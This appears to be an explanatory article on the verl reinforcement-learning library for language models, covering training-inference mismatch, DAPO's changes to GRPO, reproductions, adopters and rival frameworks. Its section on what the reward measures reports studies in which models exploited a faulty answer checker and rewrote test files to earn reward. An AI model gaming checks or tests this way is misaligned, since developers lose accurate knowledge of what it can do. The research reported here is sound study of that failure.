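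The superscripts show whether the training engine or the generation engine computed the probability, and the subscripts show which weights it used. The first factor measures how far the weights have moved, including during any delay from asynchronous training. The second measures the training-inference mismatch and should be exactly 1, because both engines use the same weights.

Suppose the generation engine gives a token a probability of 0.50, and the training engine gives it 0.40 with the same weights. After some updates, the training engine gives it 0.44. The updates raised the probability by a factor of 1.10, but the mismatch between the engines contributes a factor of 0.80. The combined ratio is 0.44/0.50, or 0.88, so the token appears to have become less likely.

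The engines compute different probabilities because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order can vary because generation and training software use different routines, and it can also depend on how many requests are in a batch. Most differences are tiny, but *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found tokens in a 1.7B model whose log-probabilities differed by nearly 1, so one engine's probability was about 2.7 times the other's.

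To test whether this mismatch matters, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduced VeXact, a generation engine for verl whose probabilities match those of FSDP training bit for bit. It uses the same model code as the trainer and adds numbers in a fixed order. The first experiments used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes one update per batch, so stale weights could not affect the result. With vLLM, a 30B mixture-of-experts model improved until about step 280, after which its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its AIME score from 29.3% to 6.7%. With VeXact, the reward reached 0.753 and the AIME score 53.4%. This is strong evidence that mismatch alone can ruin a run, even in synchronous training.

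GRPO had the same problem with both common ways of obtaining the old probability. In recomputation, the training engine calculates it again. In the example above, GRPO's ratio would then include the factor of 1.10 but omit the 0.80. In an experiment with a 1.7B model, recomputation eventually brought the reward close to zero, while VeXact kept it around 0.93. Bypass, the default in verl's fully asynchronous trainer, uses the generation engine's own number and gives the full ratio of 0.88. With bypass, the reward dropped to about 0.4. The ratio is correct, but the update still improves the probabilities as the training engine computes them, and these improvements don't always carry over to generation. In a separate check on early training steps, 17.3% of tokens moved in the opposite direction to the one their advantage called for, compared with none under VeXact.

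Exact matching is usually slower because it requires routines that add numbers in a fixed order. Importance sampling leaves the engines as they are and reweights each token's contribution by the missing factor, which is 0.80 in the example. Yao, Liu and colleagues proposed a truncated version for this mismatch, which caps the weight, and verl adopted it. If a token had a probability of 0.02 in generation and 0.10 in training, its weight would be 5, and a cap of 2 would keep it from dominating the update. Rejection sampling discards extreme cases instead. verl's *v0.6.1* release notes, from November 2025, describe a comprehensive overhaul of these corrections.

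In the VeXact experiments, a combination of existing corrections closely followed the exact-match run, so training with ordinary engines can avoid collapse. But the corrections need careful tuning, and filters can discard a lot of data. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) describes a run by the company Fireworks in which clipping discarded about 45% of tokens and the reward collapsed around step 20. A run with identical probabilities in both engines clipped no tokens and remained stable.

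Researchers disagree about whether to correct the mismatch or remove it. In *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, Ryabinin (2026) argues that removing it completely would slow generation too much. He traces the instability to a small, persistent bias that accumulates from step to step, and cancels it by adding a term to the update. On models of 0.6B to 30B parameters, this method matched or outperformed importance sampling when the engines used quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save time and memory.

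By November 2026 exact matching added much less overhead. *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it reduced generation throughput by 8.7% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The paper also introduces REINFORCE Zero, a method from NVIDIA Research and the company Inferact that first makes the two engines agree, then uses uncapped importance sampling to correct only for stale weights. Training remained stable for 20,000 updates, and the actor could still learn tool use from samples 64 weight versions old. Throughput was 2.40 times that of synchronous training with the same exact-match routines. The paper's summary doesn't name the training framework, so these figures can't count as results for verl. They still weaken the argument that exact matching is impractical, at least where developers have already adapted the routines to their model and hardware.

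## Who trains models with verl, and what are the alternatives?

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. It published the weights but not the training code or data. Developers who wanted to repeat the work needed software that could run GRPO on a cluster, and verl had been public since November 2024.

Some of the reproductions were small. verl's package page lists TinyZero, which repeated the recipe for R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone. Logic-RL did the same with 2,000 logic puzzles. Matching DeepSeek's results on a larger model was harder. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, ran GRPO on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B base model and scored 30% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reported 47% with the same base model. They suspected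 that the R1 paper had left out critical details. In *DAPO*, published in March 2025, they described changes that closed the gap, and they released training code based on verl.

### DAPO's changes to GRPO

DAPO stands for Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization. It makes four changes to GRPO, each aimed at a problem the researchers saw in their own runs.

Clip-Higher lets each update raise a rare token's probability further. With GRPO's usual limit of 20%, an update can raise a token's probability from 0.01 to about 0.012. The limit doesn't constrain a token at 0.9, since 20% more would be 1.08. Common tokens therefore come to dominate, and the actor's responses to a prompt can end up nearly identical. DAPO raises the upper limit to 28% and keeps the lower one at 20%. If every batch moved a token exactly to the limit, going from 0.01 to 0.5 would take 16 batches instead of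 22.

DAPO's dynamic sampling discards prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong, because the actor learns nothing from them, and generates responses to other prompts until the batch is full. Without this step, the useful part of each batch would shrink as the actor improves, because more prompts would have only correct responses.

GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each response and then over the responses, so each token in a 10,000-token response has a tenth of the influence of a token in a 1,000-token response. Long stretches of gibberish or repetition therefore get only a weak penalty, and *DAPO* reports that response lengths grew unhealthily. DAPO instead uses a token-level loss, which averages over all the tokens at once so that each has the same influence.

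Responses stop at 20,480 tokens, and by default an unfinished response counts as a failure even if its reasoning was sound. DAPO's overlong reward shaping instead subtracts a penalty that grows linearly from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at the limit, so a response of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5.

DAPO also drops the penalty for moving away from the reference model, because a reasoning model is expected to change a lot. The actor is then the only large model in the system.

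### How well the result held up

The full method scored 50% on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem, with half as many training steps as DeepSeek's model. Its three-point lead over that model amounts to about one of the test's 30 problems. Counting steps also favours DAPO, because dynamic sampling generates responses that are never used in an update. In verl's version of the recipe, each round generates responses to 1,536 prompts to fill a training batch of 512. Yu and colleagues argue that generation time depends mostly on the slowest responses anyway, and that training reached the same accuracy sooner with dynamic sampling than without it.

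The website for *DAPO*, a project by ByteDance Seed and Tsinghua AIR, lists the algorithm, dataset, answer checker, model weights and training script as public. The dataset has 17,000 mathematics problems, which the researchers modified so that every answer is a whole number that a simple program can check. If the original answer had the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, they changed the question to ask for $a+b+c$.

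The 50% result itself came from an internal codebase based on verl. According to the project's README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the team had at first verified only a simpler version on the public code, with a score of 44%. By June 2025 the public code had matched the full result. This table sets the paper's figures beside those runs:

| Changes so far, each added to the row above | Score in the paper | Score with public verl code |
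|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% | – |
| Ignore unfinished responses | 36% | – |
| Clip-Higher | 38% | – |
| Overlong reward shaping | 41% | 44% |
| Token-level loss | 42% | 50% |
| Dynamic sampling | 50% | 52% |

The reruns reproduced the overall result, but the individual techniques contributed different amounts. Dynamic sampling adds 8 points in the paper and 2 with the public code, while token-level loss adds 1 point in the paper and 6 with the public code. The 44% run used different GPUs and older software, which may account for part of the gap to the next row. The public runs also omitted the step in the second row, as did most of the paper's experiments, including the best one, according to verl's documentation. The reruns weren't independent, because Yuxuan Tong and Guangming Sheng, who carried them out, also co-wrote the DAPO paper.

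### Documented users and listed ones

ByteDance trained its own models with verl. According to the project's news items, these include a reasoning preview of Doubao-1.5-pro, which scored 70% on AIME in January 2025, and Seed-Thinking-v1.5, which scored 86.7% on AIME 2024 that April. ByteDance also developed VAPO, a version of PPO that brings back the critic. A 32B Qwen base model trained with VAPO scored 60.4% on AIME 2024, which suggests that a critic can still be worth training. Leading models have since solved far harder problems, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

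Developers outside ByteDance also use verl. Its package page lists more than 70 projects built with it, and developers can add their own. Search-R1 trains models to run searches while they reason. Microsoft's rStar2-Agent is a 14-billion-parameter model that learned to use tools for mathematics in 510 training steps. According to verl's news items, Mind Lab trained a trillion-parameter model with GRPO on 64 H800 GPUs.

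Mind Lab's run was possible because it used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. At the 14 bytes per parameter that HybridFlow needed, ordinary training of a trillion parameters would take 14,000 GB of memory, but 64 H800s have only 5,120 GB. With LoRA, only the added matrices need gradients and optimizer data, and they usually have less than 1% as many parameters as the model.

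A separate list names organisations that have "adopted and contributed" to verl, including Alibaba's Qwen team, Moonshot AI, Microsoft Research, Amazon, LinkedIn and NVIDIA's research division. It doesn't distinguish adopters from contributors or describe what each did. A company could be listed because one team ran an experiment, so inclusion is weak evidence that a company trains its main models with verl.

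Research papers, such as the one on HetRL, give firmer evidence because they describe the training setup. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) used verl to train 4B- and 32B-parameter Qwen models on DAPO's dataset, holding out 1,000 problems for validation. Researchers were therefore still using the dataset 19 months after its release.

### What the reward measures

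verl trains the actor on whatever reward its user supplies. The library doesn't check whether a high score means that the response is correct, honest or safe. Safe-RLHF is one option for penalising unsafe responses, but users have to choose it and provide the safety model.

Two experiments show how much the results of GRPO training depend on the reward. They concern the algorithm, not a particular library. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a faulty checker accepted some wrong answers. Over a short run of 320 responses, the share of answers it accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same pattern appeared in all five repetitions.

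Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, studied where such behaviour comes from. Their models had to combine given numbers to reach a target value. They could edit both the solution file and the test file, so they could earn the reward by solving the problem or by rewriting the test. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat.

The researchers then took the models that hadn't cheated and trained them on about 15,600 example solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which cheated. After that, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's cheating rate to 96%, though Llama 3.1 8B's stayed near zero. The researchers had kept the examples that passed the test, which included the cheating ones. Developers who train on another model's output before using verl could make the same mistake, and a correct implementation of GRPO would then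 reinforce the cheating.

### From ByteDance's account to verl-project

In January 2026, verl's code moved from Volcano Engine's GitHub account to a new organisation called verl-project. ByteDance remains prominent in the project. Volcano Engine and NVIDIA hosted a developer meeting in Shanghai that month, and the package page still carries a recruitment notice for the Seed team.

verl also spread beyond NVIDIA's hardware. It runs on AMD's MI300X, MI325X and MI355X GPUs, with vLLM as the tested generation engine and support for SGLang in progress. It also supports Huawei's Ascend chips, which matter to Chinese developers because US export controls limit their access to NVIDIA's best products.

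In 2026 the project added a family of companion packages:

| Package | First listed release | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| uni-agent | May | Building, running and training agents |
| VeRL-Omni | May | Training image, video and multimodal models |
| verl-SpeCo | June | Training the small draft models that speed up generation |
| RL-Insight | July | Monitoring training runs |
| VeRL-Tinker | August | Running training loops written for the Tinker service on one's own GPUs |
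| verl-vla | August | Training models that control robots |

Putting these uses in separate packages keeps the main library smaller, but users may depend on several packages that change at different speeds.

### The alternatives

verl was by far the most popular of the 16 open-source libraries in Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of asynchronous training from March 2026. It had 19,673 stars on GitHub, compared with 8,952 for the runner-up, ART. Stars measure interest more than use. Hugging Face wrote the survey to guide the design of an asynchronous trainer for its own library, TRL, so it had a practical reason to study the others closely. Its findings for verl and five rivals were:

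| Library | Main developer | Coordination | Generation engines | Training engines | Handling of stale samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | ByteDance | Ray | vLLM, SGLang | FSDP, Megatron | Reweights them |
| NeMo-RL | NVIDIA | Ray | vLLM, SGLang, Megatron | FSDP2, Megatron | Drops those that are too old |
| slime | THUDM, a group at Tsinghua | Ray | SGLang | Megatron | Reweights them |
| AReaL | Ant Group | Plain Python, Ray optional | vLLM, SGLang | FSDP2, Megatron, Archon | Limits their age, optionally reweights |
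| SkyRL | NovaSky | Ray and plain Python | vLLM, SGLang | FSDP, Megatron | Limits their age |
| prime-rl | Prime Intellect | Plain Python | vLLM | FSDP2 | Limits their age, drops and reweights |

All six could generate and train at the same time. TRL could not yet do so in March 2026. Its GRPO trainer ran generation, scoring and updating one after another in a single function, which made it easy to follow but left GPUs idle. OpenRLHF was not among the 16 libraries. Like verl, it uses Ray and vLLM, but it trains with DeepSpeed's ZeRO.

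Whether a library uses Ray affects how easy it is to modify and debug. Ray places processes on suitable machines, restarts them after failures and moves data between them. These services help in runs that last days on many GPUs, and half of the surveyed libraries rely on Ray. But Ray is large, with its own scheduler and dashboard, and errors can be hard to trace through it. AReaL and prime-rl use ordinary Python tools instead, which Hugging Face considers simpler when a team controls all its software and the layout of its cluster is fixed.

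Even fewer libraries can train large mixture-of-experts models efficiently, because doing so requires placing different experts on different GPUs, a technique called expert parallelism. Libraries that rely on ZeRO can load such a model, but they gather every expert on every pass, even though each token needs only a few. Hugging Face named verl, slime, NeMo-RL and prime-rl among the few that handled expert parallelism correctly. It also rated verl's support for LoRA the most complete, whereas slime had none.

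The survey is better evidence of which features existed than of how fast they were. It gives about 20 milliseconds for verl to send new weights to the generation engine, and 100 to 500 milliseconds for most rivals, but verl's own developers measured 4.4 seconds for a 30B model.

There is no standard measure of how easy these frameworks are to modify. Anyscale's *Open Source RL Libraries for LLMs* acknowledges that some of its comparisons are subjective, and Anyscale, the company behind Ray, has an interest in the outcome. verl's single controller makes it easy to change the order of the steps, but someone who wants to change how weights or data move has to understand Ray, a training engine and a generation engine. TRL is simpler to use for a small model on one machine.

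### A recent speed test against verl

*Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (Chikhi, Zuin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system developed largely at Huawei and compares it with verl 0.7.1 and with MindSpeed-RL, a framework for Huawei's chips. The system uses a small model to predict the length of each response, batches prompts with similar predictions together, and mixes short and long batches so that the trainer receives a steady supply of responses.

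The test ran on 64 Ascend chips with mathematics problems and a limit of 8,192 tokens per response. The verl times in the table are calculated from the percentage reductions that Chikhi and colleagues report.

| Model | New system | verl 0.7.1 | MindSpeed-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 215 s | about 537 s | 927 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 231 s | about 615 s | 928 s |

The new system took 60% to 62.5% less time per iteration than verl, but the scheduling idea explains only a small part of this. Scheduling saved 10.9% when the researchers tested their own system with and without it. The layouts also differed. Both systems used 32 chips for generation, but verl split each of its four copies of the actor across eight chips, while the new system split each of its 16 copies across two. Sheng and colleagues had already found that an eight-way split can make generation much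 slower than a two-way one.

verl was also running its one-step trainer, although a fully asynchronous one existed, and it trained with FSDP, which its developers rate as slow for mixture-of-experts models. A better-tuned verl might close much of the gap. The result is still relevant to ordinary users, who may not know which of the many settings to change.

### Failed reproductions and breaking changes

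The number of settings also makes results hard to reproduce. One question in the DAPO recipe's FAQ is why people can't get similar results after modifying the recipe. verl's maintainers replied that reinforcement-learning infrastructure still has "inherent unrobustness" and strongly recommended changing one thing at a time. They also warned that CUDA graphs, which speed up generation by replaying recorded GPU operations, might make the trained model worse. In June 2025 they were still looking for the cause. On verl's package page, the maintainers warn against using vLLM 0.7 because of bugs that can exhaust GPU memory.

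Frequent restructuring also causes trouble. In January 2026 the maintainers moved most recipes into a separate repository and put the asynchronous trainers in an experimental folder, so code that depended on the old locations needed changes.

The maintainers now include a file with each recipe that names the verl release or the exact state of the code it needs. For DAPO, they also kept a frozen copy for reproducing the original runs, alongside one that they update with the library. Researchers can therefore repeat an old experiment, but they may have to adapt the code themselves to use a recipe with a newer trainer.
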